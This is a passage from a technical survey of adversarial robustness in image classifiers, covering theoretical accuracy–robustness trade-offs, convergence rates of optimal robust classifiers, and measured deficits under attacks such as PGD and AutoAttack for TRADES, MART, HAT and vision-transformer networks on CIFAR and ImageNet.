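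Suppose that q is 0.95, η is 0.3, there are 100 weak features, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.6. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs. It has no deficit, because the strong feature equals −1 or +1 and a change of 0.6 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses the sign of the average of the weak features is wrong on only 0.13% of inputs without an attack, because the average has a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.1. But if the attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.6 against the label, this classifier is wrong on 99.87% of inputs.

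A cleverer combination of the features does not help. After the shift, an input with label +1 has the weak features of an ordinary input with label −1. If its strong feature is +1, which is the common case, it looks exactly like one of the rare −1 inputs whose strong feature is misleading. A classifier that answers +1 is right about the attacked input and wrong about the ordinary one. Every correct answer under attack therefore corresponds to an error on ordinary data that is at most q/(1 − q) times rarer, which gives

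1 − J(A) ≤ q/(1 − q) × R(A).

The factor here is 19, so a classifier with a natural risk of 1% is right on at most 19% of attacked inputs, and its deficit is at least 80%.

Morris and colleagues describe this conflict as one "over all linear classifiers". The inequality above holds for any classifier, linear or not, because the argument only compares probabilities. It requires a budget of at least 2η, which lets the attacker make the weak features point to the wrong label. With a budget of 0.03, the average of the weak features would be wrong on only 0.35% of attacked inputs.

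### Conflicts that come from simple classifiers

Nakkiran (2019) constructed a problem in which the family of classifiers matters. As Morris and colleagues report it, every linear classifier for this problem satisfies

J(A) + R(A)^γ ≥ 1

for some positive γ. If γ were ½, for example, a natural risk of 1% would force the adversarial risk up to at least 90%. Nakkiran blamed the simplicity of linear classifiers for this, and proposed that robustness may require more complex ones.

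When classifiers are restricted to a simple family, such as straight lines, lowering the deficit can reduce accuracy. Suppose half of the inputs lie at (0, 0) and have label 0, while the other half have label 1 and are split equally between (−10, 0.1) and (10, 0.1). The attacker's budget is 1. A straight line can separate the classes only by passing through the gap of 0.1 between the origin and the segment that joins the other two points. All three points are then close enough to the line for the attacker to push every input across it, so the deficit is 100%. Any other line misclassifies at least a quarter of the inputs. A vertical line at x = 5, with label 1 on its right, has a natural risk of 25% and no deficit.

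A classifier that assigns label 0 inside a circle of radius 5 around the origin has zero natural risk and zero deficit. In this example, lowering the deficit reduces accuracy only if the classifier must be linear.

### Normal classes and the effect of imbalance

For two normally distributed classes, a linear classifier performs best under attack, and allowing nonlinear classifiers does not necessarily remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Dobriban and colleagues assume that both classes have the same spread in every direction and that the attacker's budget, measured in Euclidean distance, is less than half the distance between the class means. They prove that for any classifier, some linear classifier has natural and adversarial risks that are both at least as low.

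The proof uses the fact that, under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability of any set with the same initial probability when it expands by ε in every direction. The proof replaces a classifier's label-0 region with a half-space that contains the same share of class 1, and its label-1 region with a half-space that contains the same share of class 0. Neither replacement adds natural errors or makes the attacker's task easier. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, shows that the two half-spaces overlap, so they can shrink until they meet at one flat boundary.

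Using deep networks, more computing power or more data therefore cannot improve on the best linear classifiers for this problem. For one-dimensional data, Dobriban and colleagues also show that if a classifier's intervals are all wider than 2ε and its adversarial risk is close to R*, its label regions must be close to half-lines.

In the example with a 75:25 split and a budget of 0.5, the useful thresholds run from 0.549 to 1.099. Raising the threshold from 0.549 to 0.8 adds 0.5 points of natural risk and removes 1.3 points of adversarial risk. Raising it further to 1.099 adds another 1.6 points of natural risk and removes only 0.5 points of adversarial risk. The first increase therefore achieves most of the total reduction in adversarial risk with about a quarter of the total increase in natural risk.

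The price depends on the class shares. With means at −1 and +1, the best threshold under attack is

t = ln(w0/w1) / (2(1 − ε)).

A budget of 0.5 doubles the threshold, which has the same effect as squaring the ratio of the classes. For example, the best threshold under attack for a 3:1 ratio is the ordinary Bayes threshold for a 9:1 ratio. The next table gives the results for several class shares at this budget. Its last two columns give the fraction of class-1 inputs that each classifier gets wrong without an attack.

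| Share of class 0 | Bayes threshold | Best threshold under attack | Added natural risk | Class-1 errors, Bayes | Class-1 errors, best under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 points | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 60% | 0.203 | 0.405 | 0.5 points | 21.3% | 27.6% |
| 75% | 0.549 | 1.099 | 2.1 points | 32.6% | 53.9% |
| 90% | 1.099 | 2.197 | 1.9 points | 53.9% | 88.4% |

With equal shares, the same threshold is best for both risks, so there is no conflict. With unequal shares, the defence moves the boundary into the rarer class. The added natural risk is smaller at 90% than at 75% only because class 1 makes up a tenth of the inputs and the classifier already gets more than half of that class wrong. The average risk doesn't show that the added errors fall on class 1. If class 1 were fraud, the defended classifier in the last row would miss 88% of it even without an attack.

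Dobriban and colleagues find that with three classes, a small change in the attack budget or the class shares can make the best classifier under attack jump from one form to another, which does not happen with two classes.

### Separated classes

Normal distributions overlap everywhere, so any boundary between them runs through some data. If the classes lie far enough apart, the boundary can run through empty space. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) credits Yang and co-authors (2020) with showing that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict when the data are well separated.

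A boundary through the middle of a gap wider than 2ε has no deficit. If the gap is that wide and every label is certain, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest possible input has such a boundary and makes no natural errors.

Yang and co-authors measured several image datasets and argued that images from different classes are farther apart than the budgets in common use. The distance needs to exceed twice the budget, however, and two classes can overlap among images that nobody collected even if every pair in the sample is far apart. The earlier estimates of J* for CIFAR-10 have the same limitation.

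Even if the separation is real, the result only shows that a good classifier exists. That classifier may have a very complicated boundary, and a training method may not find it.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Javanmard and Mehrabi, who call the deficit "boundary risk", consider overlapping classes whose inputs have d coordinates but depend on only k hidden numbers. They cite estimates that MNIST's handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, vary in about 14 independent ways, and that CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, vary in about 35.

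In one of the two models, the hidden numbers follow one normal distribution for each class. A matrix W turns the k hidden numbers into d coordinates, and an increasing function φ, whose slope never falls below some positive value, then rescales each coordinate. If the attacker's budget ε limits the straight-line distance, the deficit of the Bayes classifier goes to zero as d grows whenever ε/σ does, where σ is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction of the hidden space. The same condition is enough in the other model, where the probability of each label depends on a weighted sum of the hidden numbers.

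In the simplest case, every coordinate is a copy of one hidden number. Suppose there are 100 copies and the number follows the two normal classes with a 75:25 split. The Bayes classifier can compare the average of the copies with 0.549. An attacker with a straight-line budget of 0.5 can change that average by at most 0.05, because the budget is spread over 100 coordinates. The deficit falls from 11.3% with one copy to 0.9% with 100, while the natural risk stays at 12.7%.

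The result depends heavily on how the budget measures distance. If the attacker can change *every* coordinate by 0.5, the average also moves by 0.5, and the deficit is 11.3% however many copies there are. For a per-coordinate budget ε, Javanmard and Mehrabi's general condition requires ε√d/σ to go to zero. In their main example σ equals √(d/k), so ε√k must go to zero. This condition doesn't depend on the number of pixels, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a fixed budget per pixel, the usual kind in image experiments.

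Some accurate classifiers are vulnerable despite the structure of the data. With 100 copies, a classifier that compares only the first coordinate with 0.549 gives every unattacked input the same label as the classifier that uses the average, so it has the same natural risk. But the attacker can use the whole budget on that coordinate, which makes the deficit 11.3%. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove more generally that, in their model with equally common classes, a classifier that uses only the sign of the first coordinate has a deficit above a positive constant that does not depend on k or d.

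In the simplest version of the model, where φ leaves the coordinates unchanged, one can find a classifier with a small deficit without knowing W. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that under the same condition on W, adversarial training of a linear classifier also brings the deficit to zero as d grows. They found the same pattern in simulations with other choices of φ. They also fitted a statistical model to MNIST digits, generated new images from it and computed its Bayes classifier exactly. That classifier's deficit shrank as the ratio of pixels to hidden dimensions grew.

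### Hausdorff distance

In the example with copies, adding coordinates has the same effect as shrinking the attacker's budget. Morris, Murray and their co-author study small budgets for much more general distributions. They ask how far the best classifier under attack, A_ε, can be from the Bayes classifier, A₀, in Hausdorff distance.

To find the Hausdorff distance between two sets, take each point of either set and measure how far it is from the nearest point of the other set. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance:

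d_H(A, E) = max { sup over x in A of d(x, E), sup over x in E of d(x, A) }.

For classifiers that give label 1 above 0.549 and above 1.099, the Hausdorff distance between the label-1 sets is 0.55. Suppose the lower-threshold classifier also gives label 1 to a tiny island around −3. The island may contain almost no data, but it is about 3.5 from the rest of the set, so adding it changes the set by a Hausdorff distance of about 3.5. Earlier convergence results measured only the volume on which two classifiers disagree, so such islands could still appear anywhere even as that volume shrank.

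The Hausdorff distance is less sensitive to holes. Cutting a tiny hole deep inside A barely changes the distance, because the points removed are close to points that remain in A. The proofs handle holes by applying the same argument to the region with label 0, where a hole is an island.

### Convergence to the Bayes classifier

Morris and Murray assume that the class densities are continuous and bounded. They prove that if the Bayes classifier A₀ is essentially unique, A_ε converges to it in Hausdorff distance on every bounded region as the budget goes to zero. For any small distance η, once the budget is small enough, A_ε contains every point of the region that lies at least η inside A₀ and no point that lies η or more outside it. If there are several Bayes classifiers, A_ε ends up between the smallest and the largest of them.

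The restriction to a bounded region matters because both densities may approach zero far from the data. The advantage of the correct label then becomes arbitrarily small, so no single budget is small enough everywhere.

To obtain a rate, Morris and Murray add a *non-degeneracy* condition. The difference w0ρ0 − w1ρ1 must be continuously differentiable, and the length of its gradient must stay above some positive constant wherever the difference is zero. The two weighted densities must therefore cross at a definite angle rather than touch or coincide. The two normal classes with a 75:25 split satisfy the condition because the difference has a slope of −0.18 at the Bayes threshold.

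The rate comes from the ball-removal argument in the previous section. For a ball of radius R where label 0 is better by a margin of at least δ, that argument requires ε to be below a multiple of Rδ^(d+1), which is the stricter of its two limits when δ is small. At a distance η from the Bayes boundary, only a ball with a radius of order η fits, and non-degeneracy gives a margin of order η as well. The budget therefore has to be below a multiple of η^(d+2). Turning this around gives a distance of at most order

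ε^(1/(d+2)).

In one dimension the bound is the cube root of ε. For images with 784 pixels the exponent is 1/786, so even when ε is one millionth the bound is 0.98, which is almost uninformative. Morris and Murray expected the true rate to be proportional to ε and attributed their weaker bound to crude volume estimates in their repeated removals.

### Rates that do not depend on the dimension

Morris and colleagues later proved the expected rate for smooth boundaries and a slower one for boundaries with corners:

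- The Hausdorff distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary is locally Lipschitz, which permits corners but no infinitely sharp spikes.
- It is at most of order ε if the boundary is smooth enough that its direction changes at a limited rate.

Both results again apply on bounded regions. They assume that the total density is positive everywhere, that the densities change at a limited rate near the boundary, and that the advantage of the correct label grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The results hold for any norm, but what counts as "smooth" depends on the norm. If the budget limits each coordinate separately, for example, some polygons count as smooth. The exponent of ε no longer depends on the dimension d, but the constant in front does. In the smooth case, that constant grows in proportion to d if the other properties of the problem stay fixed.

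The new proof needs only one removal. Let B be a ball of radius r on the side where label 0 is better, and suppose we remove from A every point within ε of B. The attacker can no longer push any class-0 input from B into A, but some class-1 inputs within 2ε of B become open to attack. Shrinking the ball of radius r + 2ε onto B maps each newly exposed class-1 input to a point where class-0 inputs used to be exposed. The removal therefore lowers the adversarial risk if the class-0 density at each such point exceeds (1 + 2ε/r)^d times the class-1 density at its counterpart, where (1 + 2ε/r)^d is the ratio of the two balls' volumes.

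For small ε, that ratio exceeds 1 by about 2εd/r. At a distance D from the Bayes boundary, label 0 has an advantage of order D. The removal is therefore worthwhile once D exceeds some multiple of ε/r, so an optimal classifier cannot extend that far.

The two rates differ because the size of the ball that fits differs. Near a corner there may be room only for a ball of radius about D, so D is at most of order ε/D, and hence at most of order √ε. Next to a smooth boundary a ball of fixed radius fits, so D is at most of order ε.

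### Whether the rates can improve

Morris and colleagues support the corner rate with an example in the plane. The Bayes classifier gives label 1 inside a right-angled corner, and the advantage of the correct label equals the distance from the boundary. They replace the adversarial risk with a simpler quantity, the natural risk plus ε times the length of the boundary. Rounding off the tip with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by about 0.43r, which lowers the second term by about 0.43εr. The rounding also mislabels an area proportional to r², where the advantage is of order r, so the natural risk rises by an amount proportional to r³. The value of r that minimizes the sum is therefore proportional to √ε.

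In this example, the tip moves back by about 0.11 with a budget of 0.01 and by 0.011 with a budget of 0.0001, so making the budget a hundred times smaller makes this distance only ten times smaller.

The calculation for the smooth rate uses a disc of radius 1. Shrinking the radius by s lowers the deficit by 2πεs and raises the error by about πs², so the best s is ε. Both calculations are heuristic because they use the simplified risk and compare only one family of shapes.

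The two normal classes provide a firmer check on the smooth rate, since Dobriban and colleagues' formula gives the exact optimum. With a 75:25 split, the threshold moves by

0.549 × ε/(1 − ε),

which is close to 0.549ε for small budgets. The rate is therefore right, and no faster rate can hold for all smooth boundaries.

| Budget ε | Best threshold under attack | Distance from 0.549 | Added natural risk | Deficit of the best classifier |
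|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.555 | 0.0055 | 0.0003 points | 0.18% |
| 0.1 | 0.610 | 0.061 | 0.033 points | 1.83% |
| 0.5 | 1.099 | 0.549 | 2.12 points | 7.43% |

As the budget shrinks, the added natural risk falls much faster than the deficit. Reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.01 divides the deficit by about 10 and the added natural risk by about 120.

### From distance to accuracy

Morris and colleagues' "geometric accuracy" is a distance, not an error rate. The following conversion explains the pattern in the table, but it is not in their paper.

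In the smooth case, A_ε and A₀ disagree only at points within a multiple of ε of the Bayes boundary. Inside a bounded region, these points fill a strip whose volume is at most of order ε. The two weighted densities are equal on the boundary and change at a limited rate, so in the strip they differ by at most order ε. The natural risk that A_ε adds is the integral of this difference over the points of disagreement:

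R(A_ε) − R(A₀) ≤ (order ε) × (order ε) = order ε².

The deficit is roughly ε times the weighted length of the boundary, so it is of order ε. For a small enough budget, the accuracy lost to the defence is therefore negligible compared with the deficit.

This also limits how much the defence can achieve. Moving the boundary by a distance of order ε changes the density of inputs around it by order ε, so the deficit changes only by order ε². At a budget of 0.1, switching from the Bayes classifier to the best classifier under attack lowers the deficit from 1.89% to 1.83%, which is twice the 0.033 percentage points it adds to natural risk. With small budgets and smooth boundaries, the defence sacrifices little accuracy because it can remove only a little of the deficit.

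For boundaries with corners, the same calculation gives only an upper bound of order ε on the added natural risk, because the width of the strip and the difference in density may both be of order √ε. In the right-angled example the added risk is smaller, of order ε^(3/2), because the classifier's boundary moves that far only at the tip of the corner.

### How much data the rates require

The results so far assume full knowledge of the distribution. Morris and colleagues also study a classifier that minimizes the adversarial risk on a finite sample of n inputs. They assume that the inputs lie in a bounded region and that both class densities stay above some positive value throughout that region. The same rates then hold with high probability if the sample is large enough.

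Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample needs about ε^(−3d/2) inputs for the √ε rate and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for the ε rate. The second figure is roughly the number needed to have an input in every ball of radius ε². With a budget of ε = 0.1, it is a million inputs in three dimensions, 10^20 in ten dimensions, and 10^1568 in 784 dimensions.

Morris and colleagues expect that about ε^(−d) inputs, times a logarithmic factor, would be enough in the smooth case, and attribute the difference to technical steps in the proof. For images, even that is far more inputs than anyone could collect. The rate for the distance between the ideal classifiers does not depend on the dimension, but the amount of data this method needs to find them grows exponentially with the dimension.

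The assumption about the densities also rules out the favourable cases described earlier, because separated classes leave regions without data, and inputs on a low-dimensional surface have no density in the full space.

### Fixed budgets and trained networks

A real attacker has a fixed budget, and the convergence theorems give little information about any particular budget. Morris and colleagues state their bounds for all budgets up to 1, but for the larger budgets they choose a constant so high that the bound exceeds the size of the region. In the striped example, where the stripes are as wide as the budget, the Bayes classifier fails on every attacked input. The budget in Tsipras and co-authors' example is also large compared with the weak features. Neither example contradicts the theorems, which describe what happens when the budget shrinks and the data stay the same.

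The theorems also allow the classifier to be any set, but a network can represent only some sets. The three-point example shows that a restricted family can create a conflict that is not in the data. Morris and colleagues present their work as the counterpart to Nakkiran's, with a guarantee for the most flexible family possible. They do not state how large a network must be for the guarantee to apply.

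Trained networks also differ from the classifier in the theorems, which has the lowest possible adversarial risk, measured by errors against a perfect attacker. Training reduces a surrogate loss against an approximate attack, without necessarily reaching the minimum. If the resulting network is less accurate than one trained without attacks, the drop in accuracy may come from the data distribution, the architecture, the particular sample or the training method, and the theorems are not enough to determine which.

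## The deficit measured in trained networks

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so researchers estimate a trained network's deficit by attacking labelled test images and counting the failures.

### Estimating the deficit from test images

Take n test images, attack the ones that the network labels correctly, and count how many of them it then gets wrong. That count divided by n estimates D. Papers rarely report this number, but most report accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and accuracy under attack (robust accuracy), and the difference between the two is the same thing:

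estimated deficit = clean accuracy − robust accuracy.

The subtraction works only if images that the network already mislabels count as errors under attack. The attacker in the definition does not alter these images, but an attack program may, and it may accidentally make the network label a few correctly. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) separates these cases by sorting training images into five groups. Two groups contain the images that the network labels correctly before the attack, divided by whether the attack succeeds, and three contain the images it mislabels. Only the correctly labelled images on which the attack succeeds count toward the deficit.

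Each test image either counts toward the deficit D or doesn't, so the standard error of the estimate is √(D(1 − D)/n) for n images. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a measured deficit of 28.3% has a standard error of 0.45 points and a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. Treating the errors of the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 0.61 points, which is too large because both accuracies come from the same images. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a fixed set of 5,000 images, for which the standard error is at most 0.71 points. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test images. Retraining the same network from another random start gives a different classifier with its own deficit.

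### Lower bounds from attacks, upper bounds from certificates

An attack that finds a harmful change within the budget proves that the image is vulnerable, but if the attack fails, a better search might still succeed. Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy under a real attack is therefore a lower bound on the deficit over the test images.

An upper bound on the deficit requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within the budget alters the network's label for a given image. Only correctly labelled images without a certificate can be part of the deficit, so clean accuracy minus certified accuracy is an upper bound.

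Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, report both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for one network that classifies MNIST's handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel. Its clean accuracy is 98.38%, its accuracy under their attack is 93.96% and its certified accuracy is 93.32%, so its deficit on the test set is between 4.42 and 5.06 points. Such a narrow range was unusual. Croce and Hein noted that on datasets like CIFAR-10, with large budgets, networks with certificates could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarially trained ones. Without a certificate, the only upper bound on a network's deficit is its clean accuracy.

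### Seven attacks on one network

Zhang and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 network from 2019 shows how much the lower bound depends on the attack. They trained it with a TRADES penalty weight, 1/λ, of 6 and a budget of 0.031 per pixel. Its clean accuracy is 84.92%, so its natural error is 15.08%.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Estimated deficit |
|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | 81.58% | 3.3 points |
| C&W | 81.24% | 3.7 points |
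| DeepFool | 61.38% | 23.5 points |
| MI-FGSM | 57.95% | 27.0 points |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | 28.3 points |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | 28.5 points |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | 31.8 points |

The first six results come from Zhang and colleagues and the last from Croce and Hein. Every row uses the same network and budget. PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the repeated gradient search that adversarial training also uses. Anyone who tested the network only with the C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, would have missed almost nine tenths of the deficit that AutoAttack found.

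A weak attack can also make the less robust of two networks look more robust. Zhang and colleagues trained a second network with a penalty weight of 1. Its robust accuracy is higher than the first network's under C&W (84.0% against 81.2%) but lower under 20-step PGD (49.1% against 56.6%).

Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 adds only 0.2 points to the estimate, but AutoAttack then found another 3.4 points, so the small gain from extra steps doesn't show that PGD had found nearly everything. One reason ordinary PGD stalls, according to Croce and Hein, is its fixed step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and restarts from the best point so far.

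The other reason is the cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of this loss nearly vanishes, and the computer may round it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes no label, but it can produce this false certainty and hide the network from PGD. Croce and Hein therefore use a ratio in which such a constant cancels:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score),

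where z_y is the score for the true class. The ratio is positive only if the network is wrong. On the 2019 TRADES network, Auto-PGD reached a robust accuracy of 55.28% with cross-entropy and 54.04% with the ratio. It reached 53.10% with a version of the ratio that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

AutoAttack combines the first and last of these searches with two others. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and Square Attack makes random changes using only the network's output scores. An image counts as vulnerable if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 of them. In the worst case, an MNIST network's published figures implied a deficit of 35 points, but AutoAttack changed every correct label, which makes the deficit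 99 points.

### TRADES networks that hide from gradients

Sometimes training itself produces a network that gradient attacks cannot search properly. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, using identical settings but different random seeds. Most of their settings resembled common practice, and some of the runs went wrong in ways the usual validation test did not reveal.

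| Run | Natural error | Deficit, 10-step PGD | Deficit, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 46.4% | 29.2 points | 33.4 points |
| Unstable | 44.1% | 27.2 points | 45.5 points |

The unstable run's deficit is 12 points larger, although PGD makes the run look better in both parts of the split. Square Attack alone cut its accuracy to 12.2%, while PGD, which has full access to the gradients, cut it only to 28.7%. An attack with less information should not do better. When it does, the usual explanation is gradient masking, in which the loss surface around the images is so jagged that following the gradient does not help the attack.

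Li and colleagues trace the problem to the label-free TRADES penalty. The search looks for attacked images whose outputs differ from those at the original images, and training pulls the two sets of outputs together. Li and colleagues suggest that the network can satisfy the penalty by making the search fail. In some epochs, accuracy on the attacked training images rose above clean accuracy, which shows that the attack was correcting mistakes. Subtracting attacked accuracy from clean accuracy would then give a negative deficit, but the true deficit cannot be negative.

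A run counts as a failure here if its accuracy under PGD exceeds its accuracy under Square Attack by at least 8 points. Failures depended heavily on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 128 images per batch, all ten runs failed at a penalty weight of 1, all ten at 3, and one in ten at 6. Batches of 512 removed the failures at a weight of 3 but not at 1. Some runs recovered without intervention. Li and colleagues propose monitoring how well the training attack converges and adding random noise to the images when it stops converging.

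The main 2019 network does not seem to have had this problem. Square Attack found a smaller deficit on it than PGD did, and AutoAttack's correction was about 3 points.

### What the penalty weight buys

Zhang and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with ten penalty weights. They reported clean accuracy and robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, and the two parts of the split are calculated from these by subtraction. The last column gives the share of correct labels that the attack overturns.

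| Penalty weight 1/λ | Natural error | Deficit | Adversarial risk | Correct labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% | 70.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 51.9% | 62.3% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 51.8% | 43.4% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 32.7% | 49.8% | 39.4% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% | 38.0% |

The deficit falls mainly because the attack overturns a much smaller fraction of the classifier's correct labels, and to a lesser extent because accuracy falls.

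As the weight increases, each added point of natural error removes steadily less of the deficit, falling from 7.4 points between weights of 0.1 and 0.2 to 1.3 points between 4 and 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the whole sweep raises natural error by 0.25 points and reduces the deficit by 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that MNIST is simply easier.

The table may understate the CIFAR-10 deficits at low weights, and therefore how much raising the weight reduced them. The sweep used batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, and Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs with those settings failed at weights of 1 and 3. They found such failures less likely on CIFAR-10, but any that occurred would have made the measured deficits too small.

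A newer sweep, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025), gave a different best weight for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Raising the weight from 2 to 6 increased the network's natural error from 4.8% to 6.9% and lowered its deficit under AutoAttack only from 24.0% to 22.4%. The adversarial risk therefore rose slightly, and it was lowest at a weight of 3. The differences in adversarial risk are at most 0.6 points, so the location of the minimum is uncertain, but there is no sign that a weight of 6 helps this network. A weight of 6 remains a common default, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, still uses it for CIFAR-10.

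### Successors to TRADES

Later methods mostly keep the two-part objective but change which images the penalty acts on or how they search for attacked images. They usually measure the difference between two outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the cross-entropy in the 2019 paper. For a fixed original image, these two measures differ by a constant, so the search finds the same attacked image with either one.

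**MART** concentrates on misclassified images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, starts from the point that an attack can only create an error where the network was right, which is also the condition in the definition of the deficit. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes their key experiment. They took a network with 87% training accuracy and selected the 13% of training images it got wrong and an equally large sample it got right. Then they repeated adversarial training but left one of the two groups unattacked. The final robustness fell drastically when the misclassified images were left unattacked, but changed little when the correctly classified ones were.

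Their training loss for an image x with true label y and attacked version x′ is

BCE(x′, y) + weight × KL( f(x), f(x′) ) × (1 − p_y(x)),

where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the true label on the unattacked image. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, rewards a high probability for the true label at x′ and also punishes a high probability for the strongest wrong label. If the network gives the true label 95%, the last factor reduces the penalty to a twentieth. If it gives only 10%, nine tenths of the penalty remains.

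This can help reduce the deficit even though misclassified images are not part of it. A training image that the network misclassifies at first can later be classified correctly, and it then adds to the deficit unless the network also resists attacks on it. MART also counteracts the TRADES penalty's tendency to spread a wrong label over the whole ball, because the first term of MART's loss pushes the network's prediction on the attacked image towards the true label.

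Researchers still disagree about whether training should emphasize misclassified images. MART increases the effect of these images on the decision boundary. *A3T* (2022) attributes many of the errors to nearby images of another class, which the network cannot fit at the same time. Its method creates milder variations of the misclassified images to reduce their effect on the boundary.

**HAT** aims to reduce natural error. It was introduced by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off*. According to the workshop version, *Helper-Based Adversarial Training*, adversarial training pushes the decision boundary farther than necessary in some of the directions that attacks use. Once the boundary is more than ε from an image, moving it farther doesn't help that image, but it can put images of the other class on the wrong side. HAT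 reduces this excess margin by adding deliberately mislabelled helper images to the training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes HAT as an extra term in the TRADES penalty.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report better accuracy without a loss of robustness. When adversarial risk is split into natural error and the deficit, this improvement shows up as a larger deficit. If natural error falls by 2 points while adversarial risk stays the same, the deficit rises by 2 points.

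**A 2026 revision** changes the search. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) finds attacked training images by maximizing the sum of both losses,

cross-entropy( y, f(x′) ) + KL( f(x), f(x′) ).

The original TRADES search maximizes only the difference between the outputs, so for a misclassified image it may well move towards the true label. The added term steers the search away from that label, as the definition of adversarial risk requires. The paper uses the KL term to prevent "pseudo-attacks" that lower the network's confidence without changing the order of the classes.

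With three or more classes, that isn't guaranteed. Suppose the network gives the true class 90% and two others 5% each, and the search can reach either of two points. At the first, the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, and the label is still right. At the second, they are 45%, 50% and 5%, and the label is wrong. Both terms are larger at the first point, so the search selects the change that causes no error.

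### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Wu and colleagues reached a clean accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 with a large vision transformer. They trained it with TRADES, mostly on images generated by a diffusion model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust networks, lists 93.68% and 73.71% for a 2024 network of the older WideResNet type. The next table splits these results and compares them with two earlier networks. The attack is always AutoAttack, and the budget is 8/255 per pixel except in the 2019 row, which uses the almost identical 0.031.

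| Network | Natural error | Deficit | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 12.9% | 43.1% | 56.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | 15.1% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| WideResNet, 2024 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Vision transformer, 2025 | 4.2% | 20.8% | 25.0% |

Between the 2019 and 2025 rows, natural error fell by 10.8 points and the deficit by 11.1, a difference within sampling error. Relative to their 2019 values, natural error fell by 72% and the deficit by 35%. Compared with Mądry and colleagues' network, the deficit fell by 22.3 points and natural error by 8.6, but natural error still fell more in proportion. The attack overturns 21.7% of the 2025 network's correct labels, down from 37.5% for the 2019 network.

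Recent progress has come mainly from lower natural error. Wu and colleagues compare their results with the leaders on RobustBench at the time, for three combinations of dataset and budget.

| Dataset and budget | Natural error, earlier leader | Natural error, transformer | Deficit, earlier leader | Deficit, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 6.7% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 20.8% |
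| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 4.5% | 3.0% | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 24.8% | 17.6% | 32.6% | 38.4% |

The transformer has the lower adversarial risk in each comparison. On CIFAR-100, however, natural error fell by 7.2 points while the deficit rose by 5.8 points, which offset most of the improvement.

The generated training images have a similar effect. A smaller transformer that Wu and colleagues trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images had a natural error of 22.8% and a deficit of 20.3% under 40-step PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, the natural error was 5.6% and the deficit 20.6%. The extra data removed three quarters of the natural error but barely changed the deficit, even though the network classified 17 percentage points more images correctly and an attack could therefore cause more errors. The transformer had probably overfitted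 the small original dataset, so other types of network may gain less.

AutoAttack can still miss part of the deficit. One RobustBench entry, MeanSparse, inserts an extra component into the 2024 WideResNet. AutoAttack measured a deficit of 18.3 points, an apparent improvement on the original network's 20.0. An attack adapted to the component, using a smooth approximation of it to calculate gradients, raised the figure to 20.5. After that correction, the modified network has a slightly higher adversarial risk than the original.

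ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, an adversarially trained network had a natural error of 36.6% and a deficit of 35.8% on ImageNet, although the budget was only 4/255 per pixel, half the usual one for CIFAR-10. The test used 1,000 images, so the standard error of the deficit is 1.5 points. Wu and colleagues report that transformers have since taken the top places on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, which they attribute to the larger supply of training images.

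### How much natural error is unavoidable

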